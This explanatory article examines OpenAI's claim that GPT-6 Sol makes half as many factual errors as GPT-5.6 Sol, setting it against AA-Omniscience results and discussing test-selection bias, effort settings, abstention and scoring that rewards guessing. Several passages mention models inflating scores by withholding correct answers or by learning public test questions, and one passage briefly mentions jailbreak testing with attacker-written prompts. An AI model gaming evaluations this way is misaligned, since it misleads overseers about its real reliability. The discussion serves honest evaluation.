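OpenAI's tests of computer use show this happening with GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. The models worked in email, messaging and project management applications, on tasks designed so that a careless model would do something harmful, such as make a purchase without permission. GPT-5.6 Sol caused a bad outcome in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%, or 82% less often. OpenAI then gave both models instructions on when to ask the user for approval, which its products include by default. The rates fell to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.0% for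 Astra, so Astra's rate was now 63% lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The instructions helped the weaker model more, so the better model's advantage shrank. Easier questions might also shrink its advantage on factual errors. But if the flagged conversations include many questions that neither model can answer, these add the same number of failures to both models and hide some of the improvement that users would see elsewhere.

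### If the old model's failures are the test

If some of the flagged conversations came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the bias could be large. Suppose two models each get 200 out of 1,000 questions wrong. For each model, 100 of the errors come from lasting gaps in its knowledge, so it will fail on those questions every time. The other 100 are slips on questions it usually gets right. The two models' gaps are unrelated.

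A tester gives the new model the 200 questions that the old model got wrong. These questions are no harder than usual for the new model, so it fails on its usual 20%, which is 40 questions. The tester would then report an 80% reduction in errors, from 200 to 40, even though the new model is no better than the old one.

Running the old model again on the same questions removes part of this bias. The old model fails on its 100 gaps again but repeats only about 11 of its 100 slips, for a total of about 111 errors. The apparent reduction is now 64%. Re-running corrects for the slips the old model happened to make the first time, but the tester's collection still contains all of the old model's gaps and only some of the new model's.

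The remaining bias depends on how similar the two models' gaps are. If the gaps were identical, GPT-6 Sol would also fail about 111 times, and the comparison would be fair. The two models probably learned from much of the same text, so they likely share many gaps.

The size of the false reduction also depends on how many of the conversations come from the old model. If a fifth of them did, and the rest came from other models with unrelated gaps, the false reduction would shrink from 64% to 26%. GPT-5.6 Sol had been out for less than eleven weeks when OpenAI made its claim, and OpenAI almost certainly had the model answer the questions again. The real bias is therefore probably smaller than in these examples, and may be close to zero.

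OpenAI acknowledges this kind of effect in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to break its safety rules. It used other models to write the prompts against past GPT models, and says it therefore expected GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol to score lower than Astra. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, to check that Astra could also resist unfamiliar attacks.

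OpenAI mentions no such separation in its short account of the flagged conversations. If it also used flagged conversations to train GPT-6 Sol, the new model may have learned the corrections to some of the errors in the test, and having GPT-5.6 Sol answer again would not remove that advantage.

### Why test on flagged conversations at all

Flagged conversations are still a sensible basis for a test, because they contain real users' questions and model errors that somebody noticed and reported. A quiz of obscure facts is easier to grade, but it may have little to do with what people want from a chatbot.

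Difficult questions also make it easier to tell two models apart. Suppose the number of flawed answers in 1,000 ordinary conversations falls from 40 to 20. Chance could account for a fair part of that difference. If the number falls from 400 to 200 in 1,000 flagged conversations, chance is very unlikely to explain it. OpenAI would need about 14 times as many ordinary conversations to get an equally clear result, and would have to check the facts in every answer.

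Easy tests also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI says it uses challenging conversations in its main safety tests because its earlier tests had become "relatively saturated", meaning that models were already scoring close to the maximum. A factuality test made up of ordinary questions would probably have the same problem.

This kind of test can show that GPT-6 Sol does better than GPT-5.6 Sol on questions that models often get wrong. To measure how often people get wrong answers in practice, OpenAI would also need a random sample of everyday conversations. It based some of its earlier claims on samples meant to represent ordinary ChatGPT use.

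### OpenAI's earlier claims of fewer errors

OpenAI had been announcing large reductions in factual errors for more than a year. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that with web search turned on, the model's responses were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's. It said that with reasoning also turned on, they were about 80% less likely to contain one than those of the reasoning model o3.

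The Verge's *OpenAI claims ChatGPT's new default model hallucinates way less* (May 2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.5 Instant brought "significant improvements in factuality across the board". The table lists this and other claims alongside the one for GPT-6 Sol.

| Model and date | Compared with | Reduction | What OpenAI counted | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-4o | about 45% | responses with an error | typical ChatGPT prompts |
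| GPT-5 with reasoning, August 2025 | o3 | about 80% | responses with an error | typical ChatGPT prompts |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 47% | false claims | prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34% | responses with a major error | prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 33% | false claims | prompts flagged by users |
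| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 18% | responses with an error | prompts flagged by users |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | 52.5% | false claims | medicine, law and finance |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% | false claims | conversations flagged by users |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in ChatGPT, August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | about 62% | responses with an error | finance, medicine and law |
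| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 update | GPT-5.5 Instant | about 68% | responses with an error | finance, medicine and law |
| GPT-6 Sol, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 50% | probably responses with an error | conversations flagged by users |

The percentages for GPT-5.2 Thinking follow from the error rates that Aigazine reported. The others are OpenAI's own.

Halving the errors is a large reduction for flagged conversations, though not unusual in this list. On prompts from such conversations, GPT-5.4 had 18% fewer flawed responses, and GPT-5.5 Instant had 37.3% fewer false claims. GPT-6 Sol's reduction would be larger than either, whether OpenAI counted responses or claims. The comparison is rough because the tests may have changed between releases.

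The two results for GPT-5.5 Instant show how much the size of the reduction depends on the questions. OpenAI compared the same two models and counted false claims both times, but the reduction was 15 percentage points larger for medicine, law and finance than for flagged conversations. A company could make an improvement look much bigger, without saying anything false, by publishing only its best result.

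### Why the percentages don't multiply

If every model in a series makes half as many errors as the one before, the third makes a quarter as many as the first. Reported reductions can be combined this way only if each comparison uses the same questions, counts errors in the same way and starts from the model that the last comparison ended with. Each of these conditions fails for at least one of OpenAI's claims.

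Suppose model A gets 40% of legal questions and 40% of flagged questions wrong. Model B gets 20% of the legal questions and 40% of the flagged ones wrong, and model C gets 20% of each wrong. The company can truthfully say that B halved A's errors on legal questions and that C halved B's errors on flagged questions. Multiplying the two reductions would suggest that C makes a quarter as many errors as A, but it makes half as many on each set.

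The August and September claims come from different sets of questions, so multiplying them may not give the true reduction in errors from GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-6 Sol, which would be 84%. Van Weelie reports that OpenAI attributes the August gain to better use of retrieved sources, which may do little for questions that the model answers from memory.

The series of comparisons also has gaps. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant, not GPT-5.4. Its July launch post for GPT-5.6 has tables of results for coding, science and office work, but no percentage for factual errors.

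Adding up announced improvements can also overstate progress, because part of a gain may only reverse an earlier regression. According to Aigazine, false claims rose from 1.1% with GPT-5 Thinking to 1.5% with GPT-5.1 Thinking, and responses with a major error rose from 7.3% to 8.8%. GPT-5.2 Thinking made 47% fewer false claims than GPT-5.1 Thinking, but only 27% fewer than GPT-5 Thinking. It had 34% fewer responses with a major error than GPT-5.1 Thinking, but only about a fifth fewer than GPT-5 Thinking.

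Ignoring all this and compounding the largest reduction reported for each model from GPT-5.2 Thinking onwards gives a total reduction of 97%, which would mean that GPT-6 Sol makes about one thirty-seventh as many errors as GPT-5.1 Thinking. This calculation mixes false claims with flawed responses, and its result doesn't correspond to any test that OpenAI ran.

The August results for Sol and Luna use the same baseline, unit and set of questions, so the two models can be compared directly. For every 100 flawed responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 32 and GPT-5.6 Luna about 38. Luna gave about 19% more flawed responses than Sol on those prompts.

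### Which GPT-5.6 Sol was the baseline?

OpenAI's documents leave some doubt about whether it compared GPT-6 Sol with the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol or the August update, but the health results in the Astra system card suggest it used the July version. OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 60.5 on HealthBench Professional there, the same as in the model's July launch post. The scores for the July versions of Terra and Luna, the two smaller GPT-5.6 models, are also unchanged. But GPT-5.5's score rose from 49.5 to 51.8 between the two documents, so OpenAI did not copy all the old scores.

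The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had tuned to write shorter answers, would probably have scored at least slightly differently. OpenAI could have used that version for the flagged conversations, since these come from ChatGPT. But the July version is the more likely baseline, because GPT-6 Sol was replacing it in Work and Codex.

In that case, the gain for people who had the August version in Chat depends on how many errors that update had already removed. If it had removed 20% of the July version's errors, then for every 100 errors the July version made, the August version would make 80 and GPT-6 Sol 50, a reduction of 37.5% from August. If the update had removed half of the errors, GPT-6 Sol would make no fewer errors than the August version.

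If OpenAI used the August version as its baseline, and that version made 20% fewer errors than the July version, then GPT-6 Sol makes 40 errors for every 100 the July version made, a reduction of 60%.

The 68% figure doesn't measure how much the August update improved on the July version. As van Weelie points out, OpenAI compared the update with GPT-5.5 Instant, not the GPT-5.6 Sol it had released a month earlier.

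## What did independent tests of factual accuracy find?

GPT-6 Sol gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Omniscience, the main outside test of factual knowledge, but the number almost certainly didn't fall by half. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the test. When GPT-5.6 Sol didn't get a question right, it gave a false answer 92% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-6 Sol. In the remaining cases, the models answered only in part or declined to answer.

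### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the AA-Omniscience test ten months before GPT-6 Sol came out. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) explain in *AA-Omniscience* that most existing tests measured general ability, while people who rely on a model for facts also need it to recognise which questions it can't answer correctly. If a test doesn't penalise wrong answers, a model that always guesses scores at least as well as one that sometimes declines to answer. AA-Omniscience deducts points for wrong answers.

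The version in use in September 2026 had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain for science, engineering and mathematics. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, an AI agent generated the questions from academic and industry sources. This makes a large test affordable, but some questions were ambiguous or wrong, and Artificial Analysis later had to revise them.

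The models answer in their own words. They have no web search or other tools, so they depend on what they learned in training. Another AI model compares each answer with a reference answer and marks it as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

Artificial Analysis calculates three scores from these marks. The last row of the table adds a fourth, the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, which is the closest to what most people mean by "mistakes".

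| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct ÷ all questions |
| Hallucination rate | incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted) |
| Combined index | 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions |
| Share answered wrongly | incorrect ÷ all questions, or hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy) |

The combined index runs from −100 to 100. It adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and counts an abstention as zero, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when its answer is more likely to be right than wrong. A model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. In the original 2025 results, only three models scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8. By early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44.

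### What a 60% hallucination rate means

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, including those it declined. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 30 wrongly, and declines the other 20. Its hallucination rate is 60% (30 of 50), although it answered only 30% of all the questions wrongly.

A model can also have a higher hallucination rate than another and still make fewer mistakes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and a combined index of 43 in early September. It must therefore have answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of about 73%. GPT-6 Sol's rate was lower, at 60%, but it probably gave more wrong answers because it answered fewer questions correctly.

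MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate at the time, 1%. It almost never gave a false answer to a question it couldn't get right. That is useful behaviour, but the rate doesn't measure how much the model knows.

### GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-6 Sol

The rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60% for GPT-6 Sol, a relative drop of 35%, with both models running at max effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the first figure on 9 September in an article about Astra, and the second three weeks later in an article on GPT-6.1 Sol.

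The bigger change is in how often the models held back. GPT-6 Sol gave a partial answer or none on 40% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A small part of GPT-6 Sol's improvement reversed an increase in the hallucination rate between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5, the model before it, but hallucinated at a higher rate. In April, Artificial Analysis had given GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a combined index of 20 at the xhigh setting, which imply a hallucination rate of about 86%. GPT-6 Sol's rate was 30% lower than GPT-5.5's and 35% lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

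We also need each model's accuracy to work out how many questions it answered wrongly. In its articles, Artificial Analysis only compares GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy with that of other models, but two of these comparisons narrow down the figure.

GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy can be worked out by comparing it with two other models. It did slightly better than GPT-5.5 on the combined index, so it scored a little over 20. With a hallucination rate of 92%, it needed an accuracy of at least 58% to reach that score. Astra scored no more than 43 on the index at max effort and had a hallucination rate of 51%, so its accuracy was at most about 63%. GPT-5.6 Sol was 4 points less accurate than Astra, which puts it at about 59% at most. Its accuracy was therefore 58% or 59%, and it answered about 38% of all the questions wrongly.

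GPT-6 Sol's accuracy is harder to determine. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6.1 Sol was 8 points more accurate than GPT-6 Sol, but the text of its article does not give either model's accuracy. The table shows what different values for GPT-6 Sol's accuracy would mean for OpenAI's claim, using 38% as the share of questions GPT-5.6 Sol answered wrongly.

| If GPT-6 Sol's accuracy was | GPT-6 Sol answered wrongly | Reduction from GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol answered wrongly | Reduction from GPT-5.6 Sol |
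|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 33% | 13% | 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 30% | 21% | 23% | 40% |
| 55% | 27% | 29% | 20% | 47% |
| 59% | 25% | 35% | 18% | 53% |
| 68% | 19% | 50% | 13% | 66% |

### Did the wrong answers halve?

GPT-6 Sol would have needed an accuracy of about 68% to halve the wrong answers. The highest accuracy Artificial Analysis had measured by early September was 67%, for Fable 5.1. GPT-6.1 Sol would also have had to reach 76%, nine points above that record. Artificial Analysis is unlikely to have left such a result out of its article on GPT-6.1 Sol.

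The real accuracy was probably much lower. If GPT-6.1 Sol was no more accurate than Astra, which costs five times as much per token, GPT-6 Sol's accuracy was at most 55%, and it gave at most 29% fewer wrong answers than GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-6.1 Sol instead matched Fable 5.1's record, the reduction would be 35%.

GPT-6 Sol probably does make fewer mistakes than GPT-5.6 Sol. For there to have been no improvement, its accuracy would have had to drop to 37%, more than 20 points below GPT-5.6 Sol's. The reduction in mistakes seems most likely to be between an eighth and a third.

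GPT-6 Sol may well have answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-5.6 Sol. If its accuracy was 55%, it got about 200 fewer of the 6,000 questions right, but also about 650 fewer wrong. That is an improvement for someone who would act on a false answer without checking it, but less so for someone who checks everything anyway and wants the model's best guess.

Users also see only the answers a model gives. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers that were marked correct or incorrect, about 39% were incorrect. For GPT-6 Sol, that share would be 33% if its accuracy was 55%, and 38% if its accuracy was 50%. GPT-6 Sol's answers may therefore have been only slightly more reliable than the older model's. Most of the improvement would then come from questions it declined to answer.

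On the combined index, GPT-6 Sol would beat GPT-5.6 Sol's score of a little over 20 only if its accuracy were above roughly 50%. Below that, losing correct answers would lower its score more than avoiding wrong ones would raise it.

### Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol

Astra answered about 19% of all questions wrongly, half of GPT-5.6 Sol's share of about 38%. Artificial Analysis announced that Astra "hallucinates half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol", referring to the hallucination rate, which fell by 45%, from 92% to 51%. The share of wrong answers fell by more because Astra also answered more questions correctly, which left fewer that it could get wrong.

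Astra gives about half as many wrong answers as GPT-5.6 Sol for any estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy between 50% and 60%. Artificial Analysis notes that some models lose accuracy when they lower their hallucination rate, but that Astra lowered its rate without losing accuracy.

OpenAI said that GPT-6 Sol approaches Astra's reliability. On this test, GPT-6 Sol's hallucination rate was 60%, closer to Astra's 51% than to GPT-5.6 Sol's 92%. The gap with Astra was proportionally wider in wrong answers, with GPT-6 Sol giving about 40% more if its accuracy was 55%.

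GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy was 8 points higher than GPT-6 Sol's, and its hallucination rate was 6 points lower. As a result, it gave about a quarter fewer wrong answers than GPT-6 Sol, a much larger improvement than the hallucination rate alone suggests. It probably gave 40% to 50% fewer wrong answers than GPT-5.6 Sol. On AA-Omniscience, "about half as many mistakes" is therefore a better description of GPT-6.1 Sol, which replaced GPT-6 Sol, than of GPT-6 Sol.

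In July, Artificial Analysis described GPT-5.6 Sol's AA-Omniscience result but not GPT-5.6 Luna's, and we don't have a rate for GPT-6 Luna either. We therefore have no independent check of OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Luna can match GPT-5.6 Sol on factual errors.

Even if Luna made as few mistakes as GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, it could still give far fewer correct answers. For example, a model with an accuracy of only 35% and a hallucination rate of 58% would answer 38% of the questions wrongly, the same share as GPT-5.6 Sol, but would leave more questions unanswered.

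### How reliable is the comparison?

Chance explains very little of the difference between the two Sol models. Each hallucination rate is based on more than 2,000 questions, so its margin of error is about two percentage points either way. Even the smaller difference between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol is too large to be due to chance.

Questions with wrong reference answers are a more serious concern, because even a perfect model loses points on them, which makes an improvement look smaller than it is. But a great many questions would have to be faulty to hide a halving of the error rate. If GPT-6 Sol appeared to get 27% of the questions wrong and GPT-5.6 Sol 38%, about one question in six would have to be faulty for GPT-6 Sol's true error rate to be half of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

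A model could also have seen some of the questions in training. Artificial Analysis published 600 of them, a tenth of the test, when it launched the test in 2025 to help developers improve their models. GPT-5.6 Sol missed about 41% of the test, so a similar model that had memorised all 600 answers would gain at most about four points of accuracy. If only GPT-6 Sol had learned them, the real reduction in mistakes would be smaller still.

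Artificial Analysis helped OpenAI evaluate the GPT-5.6 models before their release. According to its current *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, marks the answers. The reference answers limit the risk of bias, because Luna only has to decide whether a short answer agrees with the reference answer.

The firm very likely tested the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol, since it tests models through their developers' APIs. OpenAI probably used the same version, so a different baseline is unlikely to explain why OpenAI found that mistakes halved and the firm didn't.

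Artificial Analysis reported these rates at max effort, while OpenAI found the largest gains at very low settings. At the higher settings, effort seems to make little difference to scores on factual questions. GPT-5.5 was 57% accurate at xhigh and 56% at high, and Astra's combined index was one point higher at high effort than at xhigh. More thinking doesn't help much if the model never learned the fact. At low effort, however, a model may guess more readily, and the gap between the two Sol models could be wider or narrower.

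The average over 42 topics may also hide large differences between them. Jackson and colleagues found that models from three companies led in the six domains, and they advise choosing a model by its results in the relevant field. A lawyer and a programmer who both switched to GPT-6 Sol might have seen quite different changes in the number of mistakes.

### A harder version in October

On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the test with AA-Omniscience v1.1, which has 3,000 questions on the same 42 topics. The firm removed the 600 public questions and those that had become too easy for the leading models, corrected faulty questions, and added new ones. As a result, most models score lower on the new version, and the firm warns against comparing scores between versions.

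The formulas stayed the same, but the combined index is now called the Net Score. Artificial Analysis also published a new sample of questions. Across 86 models, the average score on the public questions was within 0.2 points of the average on the private ones, so the sample gives developers a fair idea of how their models would do on the whole test.

The new version, AA-Omniscience v1.1, does not settle the comparison between the two Sol models. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol (Max) vs. Grok 4.5 (High)* lists GPT-5.6 Sol's results on several of the firm's newer tests, but none on v1.1. A GPT-6 Sol score on the harder questions could not be compared directly with GPT-5.6 Sol's 92%, which comes from the old questions.

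The newer results do show that OpenAI had a lot of room to improve. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a 4% hallucination rate for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. The questions are different, but that can hardly explain the whole gap from 60%. A large, capable model can evidently learn to decline to answer nearly every time it would otherwise be wrong.

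A model can also make fewer mistakes by knowing more answers. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newer model, leads the revised test with 79% accuracy and a Net Score of 67, so it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is still about 57%, close to GPT-6 Sol's on the old version. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second in accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

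### Other outside tests

Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026), an analysis from the day after the release, describes results from the firm Artificial Analysis as the only independent measurement published on launch day. Those results mainly concern general ability and coding, where GPT-6 Sol was only slightly ahead of its predecessor.

Other testers had only a week to test GPT-6 Sol and publish results before GPT-6.1 Sol came out, so anyone who took longer would have been reporting on a superseded model. Testers who studied "Sol" in the autumn may also have used different versions, and a GPT-6.1 Sol result mistaken for GPT-6 Sol's would make GPT-6 Sol look better than it was.

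AA-Omniscience also covers only the factual errors a model makes when it answers short questions from memory. A model can still make errors when it has been given the facts, for example when it summarises a contract or a patient's file. Artificial Analysis runs two tests for errors of this second kind.

The first is a test of legal work, which the firm developed with Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. It has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. The model reads case documents and writes, for example, a memo or a deposition summary. Three AI judges then check the work against a list of requirements and compare it with the source documents. If they find a material hallucination, the task earns no credit, even if the work meets every requirement.

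The second has 60 questions about the kind of long, fragmented medical records that insurance claims handlers have to read. An answer passes only if at least two of three AI judges find it complete and consistent with the record. Each model attempts every question three times.

Both tests are stricter than a quiz because one false statement can make an otherwise good answer fail, much as it does in OpenAI's response-level rate. Incomplete answers also fail, so a model can't do well by saying very little. This would make the tests a good check on GPT-6 Sol, whose answers were much shorter than its predecessor's on OpenAI's health tests. But we don't have results for both models on either test, so the fall from 92% to 60% on AA-Omniscience remains the best outside evidence on OpenAI's claim.

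## Why can two tests of factual accuracy disagree?

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Sol made about half as many mistakes as GPT-5.6 Sol, while on AA-Omniscience the number of wrong answers probably fell by between an eighth and a third. Both results can be right, because the tests differ in their questions, in their conditions and in what counts as a mistake. OpenAI's results suggest that the choice of questions alone can produce a gap of this size.

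### Everyday questions and specialist ones

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) compares the ChatGPT version of GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of prompts. Luna's factual error rate was over 60% lower on difficult medical, legal and financial questions, but only about 30% lower on conversations that users had flagged and on prompts typical of fact-heavy ChatGPT use. The models and the grading method were the same for all three sets, so the choice of prompts affected the result. It doesn't always matter this much, since GPT-5.6 Sol cut errors by roughly 60% on all three sets.

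AA-Omniscience uses specialist questions instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give one reason obscure facts are especially hard. They study base models, which have been trained only to predict text. They expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear exactly once. Models seldom make mistakes about facts that appear often, such as Einstein's birthday.

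A new model can make fewer mistakes about obscure facts by learning more of them or by answering "I don't know" more often. With everyday questions, the model has often seen the right answer many times and goes wrong for another reason, such as misreading the question or accepting a user's false assumption. Better training can prevent those errors without teaching the model new facts. GPT-6 Sol could therefore have halved its errors on everyday questions while improving less on specialist ones.

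### Search, effort and instructions

The models had no web search on AA-Omniscience, but they may have had it in OpenAI's September test. If both models can look up the answer, differences in what they remember matter less. On BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate information on the web, OpenAI reports scores of 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra missed about 11% fewer questions than GPT-5.6 Sol, although it gave half as many wrong answers on AA-Omniscience. The two tests also use different questions, so search may explain only part of the difference between these results. Search could also widen the gap between two models if the newer one is better at recognising when it needs to look something up.

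A difference in effort settings is one of the likelier reasons the tests disagree. Artificial Analysis reported its results at max effort, while OpenAI found its largest gains at very low effort. In August, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations at the lowest settings available in ChatGPT because most people use those, but it doesn't explicitly say that this included the hallucination tests.

If the September figure comes from a low effort setting, the two tests measured different things. For example, the share of questions answered wrong might fall from 40% with the old model to 20% with the new one at low effort, but from 30% to 21% at max effort. A tester using low effort would correctly report half as many mistakes, while one using max effort would correctly report 30% fewer.

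Two tests may also use different versions of the model. The API version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 on HealthBench Professional, according to OpenAI's Astra post, but the version released in ChatGPT in August scored 54.0. OpenAI had tuned the ChatGPT version separately and may have run it at lower effort, so the 6.5-point gap has no single clear cause. Scores can also differ because a test was misconfigured. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench results for this reason.

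ChatGPT's standing instructions can also change the result. For example, an instruction to check recent events online could prevent errors the model would otherwise make. But the instructions explain little of the disagreement if OpenAI ran its test outside ChatGPT, as Artificial Analysis did.

### What the grader looks for

In the August test of flagged conversations, a language model with web access looked for factual errors anywhere in a response, and OpenAI probably graded the September test the same way. The grader for AA-Omniscience compares a short answer with a reference answer.

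The same answer can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a user asks when two countries signed a treaty, and the model correctly answers 1887 but adds the wrong city. A grader that checks only the year would mark this correct, while a grader that looks for any false statement would fail it. The answer "in the late nineteenth century" would contain nothing false, but it wouldn't fully answer the question.

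Extra detail is therefore riskier in OpenAI's test, where GPT-6 Sol may have benefited from writing shorter answers. On AA-Omniscience, a shorter answer doesn't help if the model gets the requested fact wrong.

Leaving out an uncertain detail also does less harm to a long answer. A model that explains how to apply for a visa can leave out a fee it isn't sure about and still be useful. If the question is only about the fee, leaving it out means not answering. A more cautious model could therefore avoid many errors in ordinary conversations while still answering almost every time.

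### Three models, 1,000 questions

Testers can also disagree because they treat abstentions differently. In this example, three models get the same 1,000 questions, and each response is right, wrong or an abstention.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 500 | 750 | 500 |
| Wrong | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Abstained | 200 | 100 | 350 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 30% | 15% | 15% |
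| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 37.5% | 16.7% | 23.1% |
| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | 20 | 60 | 35 |

Model B gives half as many wrong answers as model A because it knows more. But both models give a false answer to 60% of the questions they don't get right, and AA-Omniscience calls this percentage the hallucination rate.

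Model C also gives half as many wrong answers as A, but it gives no more correct ones. It abstains on 150 questions that A answered wrongly, which lowers the hallucination rate to 30%. A company could truthfully advertise either B or C as making "half as many mistakes" as A.

Only B's kind of improvement raises accuracy, and in this example only C's lowers the hallucination rate. The share of all questions answered wrongly falls equally for both. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives both a higher score, but B gains 40 points and C only 15, because B also answers 250 more questions correctly.

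A model can even lower its hallucination rate by withholding correct answers. If model A abstained on 100 questions it would have answered correctly, it would have 400 right answers, 300 wrong ones and 300 abstentions. Its hallucination rate would fall from 60% to 50%, even though it made just as many mistakes. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without the model's accuracy.

If OpenAI's grader doesn't count abstentions as flawed, its count of flawed responses can't distinguish B from C. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-6 Sol looks more like C, because its hallucination rate fell by about a third and its accuracy may well have dropped. But the treatment of abstentions can't explain the whole disagreement. Counting wrong answers as a share of all AA-Omniscience questions doesn't penalise abstentions either, and by that measure GPT-6 Sol's mistakes still fell by less than half.

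### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues, a team of three OpenAI researchers and one from Georgia Tech, argue that the usual way of scoring tests encourages models to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know." Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, because even a wild guess has some chance of earning a point.

For example, they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give some, but its grading guide suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than an answer rated fair that contains invented details. A developer who trains models to do well on such tests will tend to get models that guess instead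 of saying they don't know.

Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. The tester chooses a confidence target *t*, between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of being right. If it answers, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

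Abstaining scores zero, so answering pays only if this expression is greater than zero. Multiplying it by 1 − *t*, which is positive, gives

*p*(1 − *t*) − *t*(1 − *p*) > 0.

The two *pt* terms cancel, leaving *p* > *t*, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is greater than the target.

The penalty for a wrong answer is one point at a target of 0.5 and nine points at a target of 0.9, where one mistake cancels out nine right answers. At 0.75 the formula gives a penalty of three, but the paper lists two, which appears to be an error.

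A version of model A that guessed on its 200 unanswered questions and got 20 right would have 520 right answers and 480 wrong ones. The table shows how each model would score at different targets if its answers stayed the same.

| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | Model A | Model A, always guessing | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 520 | 750 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 200 | 40 | 600 | 350 |
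| 0.75 | 3 | −400 | −920 | 300 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2,200 | −3,800 | −600 | −850 |

Guessing raises model A's score only when wrong answers carry little or no penalty. Its guesses are right 10% of the time, so they no longer help once the target goes above 0.1.

The measures in the dispute over GPT-6 Sol correspond to different targets for how confident a model should be before it answers. Accuracy has a target of zero. AA-Omniscience's combined index, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer, has a target of 0.5. Counting only mistakes, as OpenAI does, is like setting a target very close to 1, because right answers don't make up for wrong ones. A model that always abstained would get a perfect result unless the grader penalised unhelpful answers.

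A model that is given the target can also adapt to it, guessing freely when mistakes carry no penalty and answering less often when the penalty is high. Kalai and colleagues therefore want testers to state the target in the instructions. If they don't, the ranking will depend partly on whether each model's level of caution happens to match the target.

### Does the argument hold up?

The threshold helps only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a model is 90% confident in a group of answers but only 60% are correct. With a target of 0.75, it would answer every time and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results showing that the confidence of GPT-4, an older model, matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, but less closely afterwards. Changing the scoring only gives developers a reason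 to fix this mismatch.

OpenAI's hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, which appeared two months after the paper, fell sharply with the GPT-6 models. This weakens the paper's prediction. Kalai and colleagues doubted that adding more hallucination tests would be enough while most major benchmarks still rewarded guessing, but developers can evidently train models to guess less without waiting for every benchmark to change.

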